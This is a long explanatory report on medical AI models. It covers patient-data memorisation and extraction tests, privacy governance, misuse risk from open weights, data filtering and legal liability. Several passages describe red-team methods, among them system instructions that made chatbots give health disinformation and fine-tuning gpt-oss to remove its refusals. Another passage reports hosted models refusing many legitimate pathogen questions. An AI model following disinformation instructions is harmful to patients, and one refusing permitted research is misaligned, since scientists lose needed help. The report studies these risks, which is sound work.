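Language models trained on doctors' notes can reproduce patient information from them. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to diagnose diseases using 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System. The training improved diagnosis, but the models also reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected health information from the records. One record can contain several pieces, so this is not the number of patients exposed. The researchers also checked 200 outputs by hand and found 98 cases of other potentially sensitive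 details, such as family relationships and stigmatising diagnoses.

The published model Me-LLaMA, a medical version of Meta's Llama 2, was trained on MIMIC-III, a collection of de-identified records from a Boston hospital. When prompted with 50 tokens from these records, it reproduced at least 30 consecutive tokens in 15.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for Llama 2. Larger models memorised more, and longer prompts extracted more of the memorised content. Up to 87% of that content survived fine-tuning on a new task.

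Much of what medical models memorise is harmless or useful. Li and colleagues read 800 memorised passages from Meditron, a model trained on guidelines and research articles, and found drug instructions, descriptions of genes and 192 copies of the same kind of website disclaimer. The Yale result is more worrying because its records were about real patients. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its notes should treat the new weights as carefully as the notes, even if only its own staff will use the model, because it could show a nurse in one department details of a patient in another.

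An attacker would usually need to have part of a record already. The tests used prompts taken from the training text, which someone without that text would have to guess. Tonekaboni and colleagues cite an earlier study in which simple probes failed to recover patients' identifiers from a language model trained on clinical notes, though the researchers warned that stronger attacks might work.

### Models trained on coded records

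Patient-record models learn from medical codes, so they cannot repeat sentences from their training data. Tonekaboni and colleagues ran six tests on one such model, EHRMamba2. They chose it partly because other researchers can access its training data, MIMIC-IV.

In the disclosure test, they generated many possible continuations for each patient and flagged the patient if more than 30% of them contained the sensitive diagnosis. The number of correct and incorrect flags together rose with the amount of information in the prompt:

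| Information in the prompt | Infectious disease | Substance abuse | Mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First 10 codes | 6 | 49 | 8 |
| First 20 codes | 8 | 41 | 11 |
| First 50 codes | 23 | 162 | 202 |

Someone who knows only a neighbour's age would therefore learn nothing from this model. With 50 codes, 72% of the mental-health flags were correct, but they identified only 11% of patients with a mental-health diagnosis.

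These figures don't show how much the model had memorised, because a good model should also predict better when given more information about a patient. In one case, the model predicted HIV for a patient with a very low count of a type of immune cell, which is reasonable. In another, it predicted alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old when the prompt included little besides a history of falls. Tonekaboni and colleagues count this as a failure, but heavy drinkers do fall more often, so general knowledge might explain this prediction too. They test for memorisation by changing the patient's age and running the prompt again. If the prediction disappears after a small change, it probably came from one person's memorised record.

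The membership test found no significant difference between 10,000 patients from inside and outside the training data. In another test, a classifier did no better than chance at predicting sensitive diagnoses from the model's embeddings. But the classifier may have been too weak to find the information, since records the same model generated from prompts of the same length had predicted those diagnoses fairly well.

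A newer study addresses the main weakness of these tests by consistently comparing training patients with patients left out of training. In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on the records of 228,508 MIMIC-IV patients. When they gave it up to 400 tokens of a record and asked for the next 100, it did only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points better on training patients than on the others.

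The researchers then tested whether the model would reveal depression diagnoses. For each of 300 training patients with the diagnosis, they gave the model just enough of the record to single out that patient and generated 20 continuations. At the point in training when the model predicted best, depression appeared in 16.4% of the continuations for these patients and 16.8% of those for patients with depression who were not in the training data, so the test revealed nothing specific to the training patients. But the prompts were deliberately short, and many patients' first depression code may have come after the point where the continuations ended.

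The canary test found some memorisation. Stibbe and colleagues added a random label, A or B, to the end of each patient's record and trained a second model. The model recovered training patients' labels with a score of 0.549, where guessing scores 0.5, and those of patients outside the training data with a score of 0.500. An attacker could learn very little about any one patient from such a weak signal. When the researchers deliberately overtrained a model on only 1,000 patients, it recovered the labels almost perfectly, which shows that the test can detect strong memorisation.

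The Yale models leaked much more because clinical notes contain distinctive phrases that codes lack, and because the Yale team fine-tuned on far fewer records. Model size probably matters too. Stibbe and colleagues' main model had 49.5 million parameters, or about 217 per patient, while their overtrained model had 49,500 per patient. A 7-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on 10,000 records would have 700,000 per record. This ratio is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a small hospital tuning a large model on a few thousand notes has a higher risk of leaking patient data.

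### Rare diseases and long records

A rare disease makes a patient easier to single out. Suppose a condition affects one person in 10,000. If an attacker also knows the patient's sex and year of birth, very roughly one person in 1.6 million will match all three, or about 36 people in England. Adding the month of an operation could narrow that to one person, even if the data contains no names. The model also has fewer similar patients to learn a general pattern from, so its predictions about the condition may depend on one or two people.

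Tonekaboni and colleagues prompted their model with an age and a code that appeared only once in the training data. Two of these rare codes led to confident predictions of a sensitive condition, but the codes were for sedative dependence and a mild manic episode, which largely indicate such a condition themselves. The researchers also recommend extra caution with patients over 85, who make up about 5% of the dataset and are easier to identify.

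Longer records contain more events that could be unique and more that an attacker could use as a prompt. In Stibbe and colleagues' training data, the median record had 337 tokens and the longest had 221,352. Patients with very long records are likely to be seriously ill, and a single unusual event can lead an attacker to the rest of their history. Neither study directly measured whether models memorise long records more than short ones. An average over 228,508 patients could also be low despite serious leakage for a few dozen, so developers should report results for the most unusual patients separately.

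### An illustrative membership test

In a hypothetical example, a test flags 5% of people who were in a model's training data and 1% of people who weren't. If an attacker runs it on 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 were in the training data, it flags 50 of those 1,000 and 990 of the other 99,000. Only 50 of the 1,040 flagged people, or about 5%, were in the data.

The result changes if the attacker already has reason to suspect someone. A flag multiplies the odds of membership by 5, whatever they were before:

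| What the attacker knew | Chance of membership before the test | Chance after a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing | 1% | 4.8% |
| The person attended a hospital that supplied half its patients' records | 50% | 83% |
| The person belonged to a group of whom 90% were in the data | 90% | 98% |

In the last case the attacker is nearly certain after the test, but was already fairly sure before it. Knowing more about someone can also improve the test, because the attacker can give the model a longer and more accurate record. If that increased the share of members flagged from 5% to 50%, with the same rate of false alarms, a flag would raise a 1% chance of membership to about 34%.

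Whether a person's records were in the training data matters most when that fact is itself sensitive. If a model was trained only on patients of an HIV clinic, anyone in the data has attended the clinic. An attacker learns almost nothing from finding someone in a dataset that covers nearly everyone in England, and the danger there is that the model will reveal a diagnosis.

Developers can limit such tests with differential privacy, a training method that clips each patient's influence on the weights and adds random noise. The strength of the protection depends on a number called ε. Apart from a small extra allowance, no test can flag members at more than e^ε times the rate at which it flags everyone else. If ε is 1, a test with a 1% false-alarm rate could catch at most about 2.7% of members. The noise makes the model less accurate, though, probably most of all for rare diseases, where the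 model has few patients to learn from.

### The NIH pause on sharing models

European regulators assess the legal consequences of memorisation model by model. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board advised that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if people are very unlikely to be able to extract that data from it. Otherwise the weights may count as personal data, and publishing them could be an unlawful disclosure.

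The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) takes a simpler and stricter approach to the human genetic data it holds under controlled access. Its March 2025 notice, *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications*, classes a generative model trained on this data, including its parameters, as a derivative of the data. Approved researchers may train such a model if NIH approves the use, but may share it only with collaborators who also have approval. They must give up the model when the project closes, although they can ask to renew the project. The notice covers leaks through prompts as well as weights, since it also bars researchers from entering the data into public AI tools.

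In *NOT-OD-25-118*, NIH called the ban on sharing a temporary pause and asked researchers how to manage the risk that models would memorise and leak data. NIH (2025) proposed a broader policy on controlled-access data in December and took comments until 18 March 2026. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2026) asked NIH to support reproducible AI development inside controlled-access environments. NIH does not appear to have issued a final policy, so the pause presumably still applies.

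This precaution makes sense because genetic data identifies people for life and reveals information about their relatives. But it applies equally whether a model has memorised data about thousands of people or about nobody. It also makes published results hard to check, since the researchers may no longer have the model. NIH could let researchers share models that pass tests like those of Stibbe and colleagues, at least with other approved users after a project ends.

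### Credentialed release

PhysioNet, where Google released several image models to credentialed researchers in 2023, also restricts the MIMIC records to credentialed users, who agree not to share the data or try to identify anyone. It applies similar conditions to some models trained on the records, including Me-LLaMA, which seems wise given how much of MIMIC-III that model can reproduce. PhysioNet still restricts new versions of the data this way. *ClinGuard* (2026), a paper on coordinating clinical software, used a version of MIMIC-IV that PhysioNet offers only to credentialed users.

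In 2023, Stanford researchers released CLMBR-T-base, a model trained on the coded records of about 2.6 million patients. The weights are on Hugging Face, but researchers have to apply for access and may not use them commercially.

Both arrangements let outsiders study a model that the developer couldn't responsibly release publicly. Like any vetted download, they depend on trusting researchers once they have the files.

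### NHS Foresight

The Foresight model predicts a patient's future health from past medical events. Researchers at University College London and King's College London first tried it at two NHS trusts, then trained a national version on de-identified data from about 57 million people in England. *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients* (Ball, 2025) reported that they built it on Llama 2. Because Meta had released the weights, the researchers could bring the model to the records. The model and the records stayed inside NHS England's secure research environment and under NHS control, according to NIHR Maudsley BRC (2025), a research centre that took part in the earlier trial.

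Doctors objected anyway. Family doctors had supplied some of the data for research on Covid-19. The joint IT committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) had not known that NHS England was using the data to train an AI model, according to Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern*. The committee called for a pause and wanted NHS England to refer itself to the Information Commissioner, the UK's data-protection regulator (RCGP, 2025). NHS England paused the project in June 2025.

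The privacy campaign group medConfidential (2025) complained to the regulator the following month that NHS England could not show it had made the decision properly. The regulator has corresponded with NHS England about Foresight but withheld part of that correspondence when someone requested it, according to the ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025). The regulator does not seem to have published a ruling.

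NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* still lists the project as "currently paused". The researchers published a preprint about it in August 2026. A new legal direction that year allowed wider use of the pandemic data, according to medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, a fierce attack on the people behind several British data projects. That may weaken the objection that the data was only for Covid research. But medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) reports that the team has not submitted the project for approval, and that no results had passed the checks needed to leave the secure environment before the pause.

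medConfidential wants researchers to test such models inside the environment and take out only findings that other people can check, such as which patients benefit from a drug. It argues that a large model may contain patient data in a form nobody can inspect. Canary tests offer a partial check, but the group is right that they can't prove a model safe. Keeping Foresight inside would prevent a leak through its weights. It would not answer the family doctors, who objected to NHS England using the records for training without telling them.

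## Misuse, and how much open weights add to it

Critics of open release also worry that someone could misuse a downloaded model to harm people with no connection to its training data. This worry covers at least three dangers, which involve different culprits and different kinds of model, though critics often treat them as one.

| Harm | Who might do it | What a medical model could add | Safeguards left once the weights are public |
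|---|---|---|---|
| False health information at scale | Almost anyone, from a seller of fake cures to a government | Clinical vocabulary and tone, which general models already manage | Social networks and search engines can remove or demote it |
| Unqualified or deceptive medical services | Anyone who can build an app or a website | More convincing advice, and often more accurate advice | App stores, payment companies and regulators can act against the service |
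| Help towards biological weapons | Very few people, but they could do enormous damage | Little from a clinical assistant, perhaps much more from a model that designs proteins or genomes | Gaps in the model's knowledge, checks on orders for synthetic DNA, laboratory security |

Refusals trained into a model also survive its release, but because fine-tuning can remove them, they mostly deter casual misuse.

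### The test of marginal risk

A downloaded model can help someone do harm without making the world more dangerous, if that person could have done the same with a search engine. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, therefore propose judging a release by its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what closed models and older technology already allow. Their test has six steps:

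1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Estimate how much of this harm happens without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm.
5. Ask how easily new or improved defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. None of the six showed on its own that open models had increased the risk, though their conclusions may still be correct. Applying the steps can also support the case against open release. Kapoor and colleagues found a low marginal risk from open models that search software for security flaws, but a considerable one from image models that people fine-tune to make fake sexual pictures of someone they know.

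How much open weights add to misuse depends heavily on what the open model is compared with. Releasing the weights adds little if hosted models will do the same harmful task for anyone who asks, but much more if hosted safeguards work well, which Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming.

The test's creators acknowledge that it doesn't weigh a model's benefits against its risks and can't cover kinds of misuse that nobody has thought of. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that a comparison on the day of release doesn't show how much harm a model will do later, because other people may fine-tune it. The paper recommends deciding in advance which changes should trigger a new evaluation.

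### False health information

Chatbots often give bad health advice to people who ask questions in good faith. HealthDay's *Chatbots Do Not Perform Well for Misinformation-Prone Health Topics* (2026) reports a February 2025 audit of five popular chatbots, in which two experts judged 49.6% of the answers problematic and 19.6% highly problematic. The auditors chose topics that attract misinformation, such as vaccines and stem cells, so the rate for ordinary questions is probably lower.

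Chatbots can give many more false answers when someone instructs them to. In *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models* (*Annals of Internal Medicine*, 2025), Modi, Menz and colleagues gave five chatbots system instructions to answer health questions falsely in an authoritative, scientific tone. They asked each chatbot ten questions twice, and 88 of the 100 answers were disinformation, including claims that HIV spreads through the air and that garlic can replace antibiotics.

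Four of the models were closed, and one, Meta's Llama 3.2, was open-weight. Llama and three of the closed models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and xAI's Grok Beta, gave false answers every time. Only Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet often resisted, giving 8 false answers out of 20. The researchers reached all five through APIs, so each model ran on the servers of a company that could have checked the instructions or the answers, but hosting alone did not prevent the abuse.

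The team was also able to build a similar chatbot in OpenAI's GPT Store, where customers publish their own versions of ChatGPT. The researchers then searched the store for public chatbots that seemed to give disinformation, and the ones they found did so 97% of the time, according to the respiratory-care magazine RT. Because the researchers looked for such chatbots, the figure does not measure how common they are.

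Some companies have since improved. In November 2025, much the same team sent 90 requests for false health claims to each of six consumer services (Modi, Alex and colleagues, 2026, *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*). A third of the requests were direct and the rest indirect. The table shows how many produced disinformation.

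| Service | Direct requests (of 30) | Indirect requests (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0 | 0 |
| Claude | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 0 | 58 |
| Copilot | 14 | 46 |
| Grok | 19 | 35 |
| Meta AI | 14 | 52 |

Meta AI, which ran on the open-weight model Llama 4, did only slightly worse overall than Microsoft's Copilot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5. ChatGPT, which ran on the closely related GPT-5.1, produced no disinformation. The two GPT versions differ, but part of the gap between Copilot and ChatGPT probably comes from the safeguards each company puts around its model. Copilot had refused every direct request in a similar test in 2023, so a hosted service can lose safeguards over time.

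These results come from consumer apps, but someone running a disinformation campaign might well use an API, where customers can write their own standing instructions. The study also covered only six topics, in English. Still, ChatGPT and Claude show that a company can block this kind of request, at least in its own app, whereas no developer can block it in downloaded copies.

Open models seem easier to abuse. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* found that two open-weight DeepSeek models produced nearly all the medical disinformation that researchers requested. But the most resistant model in the study, a version of GPT-4o in Copilot, produced it in 35 of 50 cases.

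Open weights don't save a propagandist much money either. Generating a million posts of 100 tokens each, or 100 million tokens in total, would cost about $22 at Vercel's price for Ling 3.0 Flash Sante and about $2,000 at Google's price for Gemini 4 Carbon. Getting people to read the posts is much harder, and social networks and search engines can intervene at that stage whichever model generated the text.

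Language models make health misinformation more persuasive. The review *Generative AI and health misinformation* points out that they often attach a long, scientific-sounding explanation of causes to a false claim, which makes the claim easier to believe and remember. General models already do this well, so a medical model probably adds little. On the evidence from 2025, open weights also added little, because most hosted models would write the same text. Open weights would add more if every company became as strict as OpenAI and Anthropic were in their apps.

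### Medical services with nobody qualified behind them

A person with no medical training can put a chatbot on the web, call it a doctor and charge for consultations. They may mean well, or they may want patients' money or data.

*Do No Harm?* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood, 2026), the largest measurement so far, covers chatbots that OpenAI itself hosts. It found 6,233 medical chatbots in the GPT Store in January 2026 and examined 1,500 of them, including the 1,000 most used. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored how far each chatbot's name, description and suggested opening questions broke OpenAI's rules on health consultations, scams, privacy and illegal activity. A clustering program then chose the cutoff score that best separated the chatbots into two groups.

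By this measure, 49.8% of the chatbots broke the rules. The rate was 54.3% among the 1,000 most used and 33.6% among the 250 least used. People checked a fifth of the sample and agreed with the automatic scores about nine times in ten.

OpenAI's rules on medical advice are vague, as Ogundoyin and colleagues acknowledge, and a chatbot could break them just by offering a diagnosis. The finding therefore doesn't mean that half of the chatbots are scams. The researchers call much of the misuse deliberate, but a chatbot's description is weak evidence of what its creator intended.

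Patients would struggle to tell which of these services are good. About 91% of the 6,233 chatbots had no user ratings. Among the most popular ones, reviews barely correlated with the accuracy of the answers, though the accuracy test only repeated one exam-style question five times. Of the 170 chatbots that could send data to outside services, only 73 had a privacy policy that the researchers could open.

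Ogundoyin and colleagues also tested ten open medical models, which averaged 0.46 out of 1 for accuracy, against 0.92 for the store's chatbots. But those models date from 2022 to 2024, so the comparison provides almost no evidence about MedGemma 2 or LingSante.

OpenAI can remove any chatbot from its store, and it could start with the 20 authors who had published about a quarter of the medical ones. One of them had published 690. With an open-weight model, a banned author could open a website the next day, and OpenAI could not stop it. Open weights therefore add to the risk, but less than it might seem, because the same author could often switch to another company's API and because OpenAI had left so many doubtful chatbots in place.

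A better medical model gives a fake clinic's customers better advice, but it also makes the clinic more believable, so customers may put off seeing a real doctor. The clinic has to advertise to find patients, so regulators can find it too. They can close it or seek legal penalties without knowing which model it uses.

### Clinical assistants and models that design biology

A clinical assistant can explain how doctors diagnose and treat an infection, which is also in textbooks. Someone trying to make a weapon needs other things, above all the skill to do difficult laboratory work correctly. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which language models did not significantly improve people's access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet alone. Models have improved greatly since then, so those studies are weak evidence about today's best models.

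A model that designs proteins or genomes works with biological sequences and may be unable to hold a conversation. It would be most useful to someone who already has laboratory skills and wants to make something new. Evidence about chatbots therefore doesn't apply to these models, or vice versa. A HealthBench score doesn't measure whether a model can design a protein, and a test of how often a chatbot refuses dangerous questions can't be used on a model that only completes sequences. Models that read X-rays don't raise the misuse concerns of either type.

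General language models are making the distinction less clear. *General-Purpose Large Language Models, such as DeepSeek V3.2, Have Evolved Protein Design*, a preprint, argues that an open-weight general model can do some protein engineering without special biological training. The *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* from SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates biological risks, found that OpenAI's hosted model could run protein-design software and reproduce published biological AI tools. The model also had the highest scores of any SecureBio had tested on three of four knowledge benchmarks.

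Most medical language models are built from general-purpose models, so developers should test everything a medical model can do, not only its clinical skills. The marginal risk of releasing its weights may still be small. Someone who wanted an open model to operate design software would have little reason to choose LingSante, because Kimi K3.1 Pro is also free to download and is far better at command-line tasks.

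### What OpenAI tested before releasing gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to estimate the worst that a skilled attacker could do with the larger of the two models. The released version scored zero on one set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, so testing that version alone would have revealed little about what a modified copy could do.

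In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had expert staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They trained a copy of gpt-oss to stop refusing requests and to be as good as possible at biology. They then compared it with OpenAI's hosted model o3 and with three open-weight models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

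The modified copy beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's four biology tests, by one point. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" level of biological risk. In SecureBio's tests, the copy did about as well as o3 and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to what people could do with existing open models, and OpenAI went ahead with it.

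This is a much better way to assess a release than counting refusals, but the comparisons are imperfect. The researchers didn't give the rival open models the same extra training, so gpt-oss looked riskier relative to them than it was. They also compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that had no refusals, which the public can't simply sign up for. An attacker using the hosted o3 would have had to get past its safeguards, so this comparison could understate what the release added. The comparison with other open models is more useful, because nobody can recall those models.

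Wallace and colleagues also warn that marginal risk can mislead developers who look at nothing else. Suppose each new open model scores 3 points higher on a biology test than the best before it. Every developer could truthfully call its own addition small, but ten releases would raise the score by 30 points.

By mid-2026 OpenAI was treating GPT-5.5 as High capability in biology, and in December the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on general benchmarks. Unless they lag much further in biology, some open models have probably reached the level at which OpenAI adds special safeguards to its own models. A developer releasing another model of the same strength could correctly say that it adds little risk, but the total risk would already be higher than when OpenAI released gpt-oss.

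### Withholding data from training

Several developers remove hazardous material from training data so that an attacker would have to train the model on it themselves. Evo 2 is an open model trained on genomes, and its developers left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological text from the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved some other biology data. The halving seems to have had little effect, because gpt-oss did about as well in biology as a similar OpenAI model trained without that reduction.

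Stricter filtering works better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. A program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list drawn from papers on hazardous biology. In the strictest version, it deleted every flagged document, about 8% to 9% of the total. In a milder version, for the last stage of training, a small language model read the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

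The filtered models did poorly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats, with no measurable loss of ability elsewhere. They also resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times as much as models protected by the best post-training methods could withstand.

Filtering didn't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone supplied along with the question, for instance through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies such as producing abusive text. If so, it would not help against health disinformation, because a model that can explain why vaccines don't cause autism can also claim that they do.

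Newer results are less encouraging for protein models. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes with and without viral proteins. In one test, they measured how well each model predicted the effects of mutations, using a correlation on which 1 is perfect. On viral proteins, the largest model scored 0.196 higher than the smallest when trained on all the data, but only 0.071 higher when trained without viral proteins. For other proteins the gain was about 0.23 either way, so the filter removed roughly what the researchers intended, though most of the loss came from a single family of viruses.

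Further training on the withheld proteins restored the lost performance for less than $80 of computing, even in the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues calculate that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. Filtering could still be far harder to undo than the alternatives, because they are so weak.

Besides computing power, an attacker needs the missing data and enough skill to use it. O'Brien and colleagues note that the documents and test questions they relied on had cost more than $200,000 to put together, even though these were fairly harmless stand-ins for the real material. Viral protein sequences, by contrast, are mostly in public databases. Filtering should therefore protect a language model better than a protein model, and in both cases it does more to stop a novice than an expert.

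Filtering the training data may protect a model better if the developer also suppresses the unwanted knowledge while the model is learning. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) tried this combination on medical knowledge. To bring the model up to the level of an unfiltered one, an attacker would have needed over 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone. The model had only 1 billion parameters, so it isn't clear that this would work in a large one. If a developer used this method and defined "hazardous biology" too broadly, hospitals would find its model very hard to adapt.

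Maiwald and colleagues conclude that protein models may also need limits on who can get the models or the data. They found some support for controlling data, because a model trained on some families of viruses didn't become much better at families it had never seen. Restricting data on the most dangerous families could therefore have a real effect.

### What restrictions cost defenders

People who develop vaccines or track outbreaks need much of the knowledge that these safeguards remove. A health agency might use a protein model to judge whether a mutation will make a virus spread faster, an ability close to the one that filtering weakened.

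Hosted models have a similar problem. SecureBio found that two leading ones, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4, refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in its tests on human pathogens and molecular biology. Those tests are designed to measure risky knowledge, so the models probably refuse everyday laboratory questions less often. But a scientist working on a dangerous virus would ask many questions like those in the tests. Hugging Face reportedly met refusals when it investigated its break-in, which suggests that security teams face the same difficulty.

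Restrictions also reduce the number of people looking for faults. In *Open-Access AI*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) argue that open models let outsiders search for weaknesses that a company's own testers might miss, though they accept that public weights also make misuse easier.

The low cost of reversing a protein model's filter helps defenders too. A competent vaccine laboratory could restore the missing ability for $80 and a few days' work, as could a competent attacker. The filter mainly holds back people without machine-learning skills, including most would-be attackers but also many biologists. To help those biologists, a developer could release the filtered model to everyone and give approved laboratories a complete one. This would bring back the difficulties of vetting, but only for scientists who need the withheld ability.

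## Who is responsible once a model is released

Suppose a software company in Munich downloads MedGemma 2, fine-tunes it to read patients' notes and suggest treatments, and sells the result to a German hospital. The tool suggests a treatment without accounting for a drug interaction, a doctor follows the suggestion, and the patient's kidneys fail. European law puts most of the responsibility on the Munich company, because it turned a general model into a tool for treating patients.

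| Party | Duties before anyone is hurt | Position after a patient is hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Rules for general-purpose AI models | Possibly liable for a defective component, if the law covers a free release |
| Software company | Certify the tool as a medical device, monitor it and report serious incidents | Liable if the tool was defective, even if the company was careful |
| Hospital | Follow the manufacturer's instructions, train staff and supervise use | Liable under national law if it was negligent |
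| Doctor | Exercise professional judgement | Liable for negligence, though the hospital or an insurer usually pays |

An American patient would sue under state law, probably starting with the doctor and the hospital, because malpractice law is much more settled than the law on defective software.

### When a model becomes a medical device

European and American law both define a medical device mainly by its intended purpose, which regulators infer from the label, the instructions and the advertising. The ability to diagnose pneumonia does not by itself make a model a medical device.

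Google presents MedGemma as a foundation for developers to adapt, which helps keep it outside device law. inclusionAI states on its page for LingSante-3.1-air-VL that it "is a research model and is not a medical device", but the same page lists imaging reports and skin-disease recognition among the model's focus areas. If Ant promoted the model to hospitals for reporting their own scans, a regulator could reasonably disregard the disclaimer.

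The Munich company's tool becomes a medical device when the company offers it for suggesting treatments. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, the second-lowest of four risk classes. The company therefore needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that European governments authorise to assess devices. It would not need one if it had used the same weights to book appointments.

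In the United States, the treatment tool might not be a device at all. Congress exempted some decision-support software in 2016, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on the exemption on 6 January 2026, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. In outline, the software has to meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and monitoring equipment.
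2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

A product that analyzes X-rays fails the first condition, so it is a device whichever model it uses. Tools for patients and caregivers are generally devices too, according to CITI Program, an American provider of research training.

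The FDA applies the same test to generative AI as to older software. Wireless-Life Sciences Alliance's *FDA CDS Guidance* (2026) stresses that using AI does not by itself trigger regulation, and that even a simple program can be a device if its reasoning is hidden. The fourth condition is probably the hardest for a language model to meet. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm. Another law firm, McDermott, warns in *FDA loosens the reins* that companies using language models should consider whether clinicians can access the training data.

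That could favour a fully open model such as EPFL's over MedGemma. But a doctor with five minutes per patient won't read hundreds of thousands of training examples. A link to the guideline behind a recommendation would help more, and a developer can supply one with any kind of model.

The FDA's 2026 guidance is more permissive than the 2022 version it replaced. The FDA will ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). Such software is still legally a device, so the FDA could resume enforcement.

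In *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, Carey reports that Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute thinks the new guidance reverses the FDA's earlier position on two uses of language models in radiology. A documentation tool may now include a diagnostic recommendation if it relies on well-understood, accepted sources and doesn't analyse the underlying image, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Covington adds that the FDA's view of many other documentation tools is still unclear. The agency has also asked for public comment on how to oversee generative AI, according to Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*.

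### Google's health licence

Google's licence for its downloadable health models, the *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use* (2024), is designed to leave the manufacturer's role to somebody else. It binds anyone who uses, copies, changes or shares the models, and its clauses would affect the Munich company in several ways.

The company must seek authorisation from the relevant health regulator "when applicable". The licence doesn't define when that is, so the company has to work it out from device law. That law already applies to the company, so the clause adds little to its duties and mainly gives Google contractual grounds to act against a company that skips certification.

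The company must also make Google's use restrictions an enforceable term of its contract with the hospital, and it must give the hospital a copy of Google's licence if the hospital receives the model. Google counts offering the model through an API as distribution, so the company must pass on the restrictions even if it keeps the files on its own server. This duty also covers a new model trained to imitate MedGemma, but not MedGemma's ordinary output, such as a draft letter.

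Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans unlicensed medical practice and misleading claims of medical expertise. It also bans automated decisions that affect people's rights or well-being in health care, but lists this ban among ways to mislead people. A company could therefore argue that it covers only deceptive automation, though Google might well disagree. A tool whose suggestions a doctor reviews should be less likely to violate the policy than one that changes prescriptions by itself.

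Another clause forbids any use that could lead a regulator to treat Google as the "manufacturer" of a medical device. Google can terminate the licence if it reasonably decides that this is likely, even if the user has broken no other term. The user must then delete every copy, including fine-tuned versions. A hospital that downloaded MedGemma to avoid depending on a supplier can run the model without Google's help, but it still depends on Google for the legal right to do so. Google does have a commercial reason not to use this power lightly.

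Finally, Google provides the models "as is" and excludes its own liability as far as the law allows. Users must also indemnify Google against claims for injuries that result from their use of the models. If the injured patient sued Google, Google could ask the Munich company to pay its legal costs and any damages, which a small company might not be able to afford.

### The MIT licence and hosted terms

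inclusionAI released LingSante-3.1-flash under the MIT licence, which also disclaims liability but has no clause about regulators or prohibited uses. The notice on Ant's previous health model says that high-stakes use requires qualified human review and compliance with health-care rules, according to inclusionAI. That is useful advice, and it may help Ant show that it did not intend the model as a device, but the MIT licence does not make following it a condition of use.

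The Munich company would need the same European certificate if it built its tool on LingSante, but it would have fewer duties to the developer, Ant. The MIT licence does not let Ant require a hospital to delete its copy in response to a regulator's interest.

Terms for hosted models can be much stricter. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) forbid customers from using the service in clinical practice, to give medical advice, or in any way that requires a medical device regulator's approval. ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service*, an automated tracker, reported that the restriction was still in place in May 2026. The terms don't govern direct use of Google Cloud, which has its own contracts.

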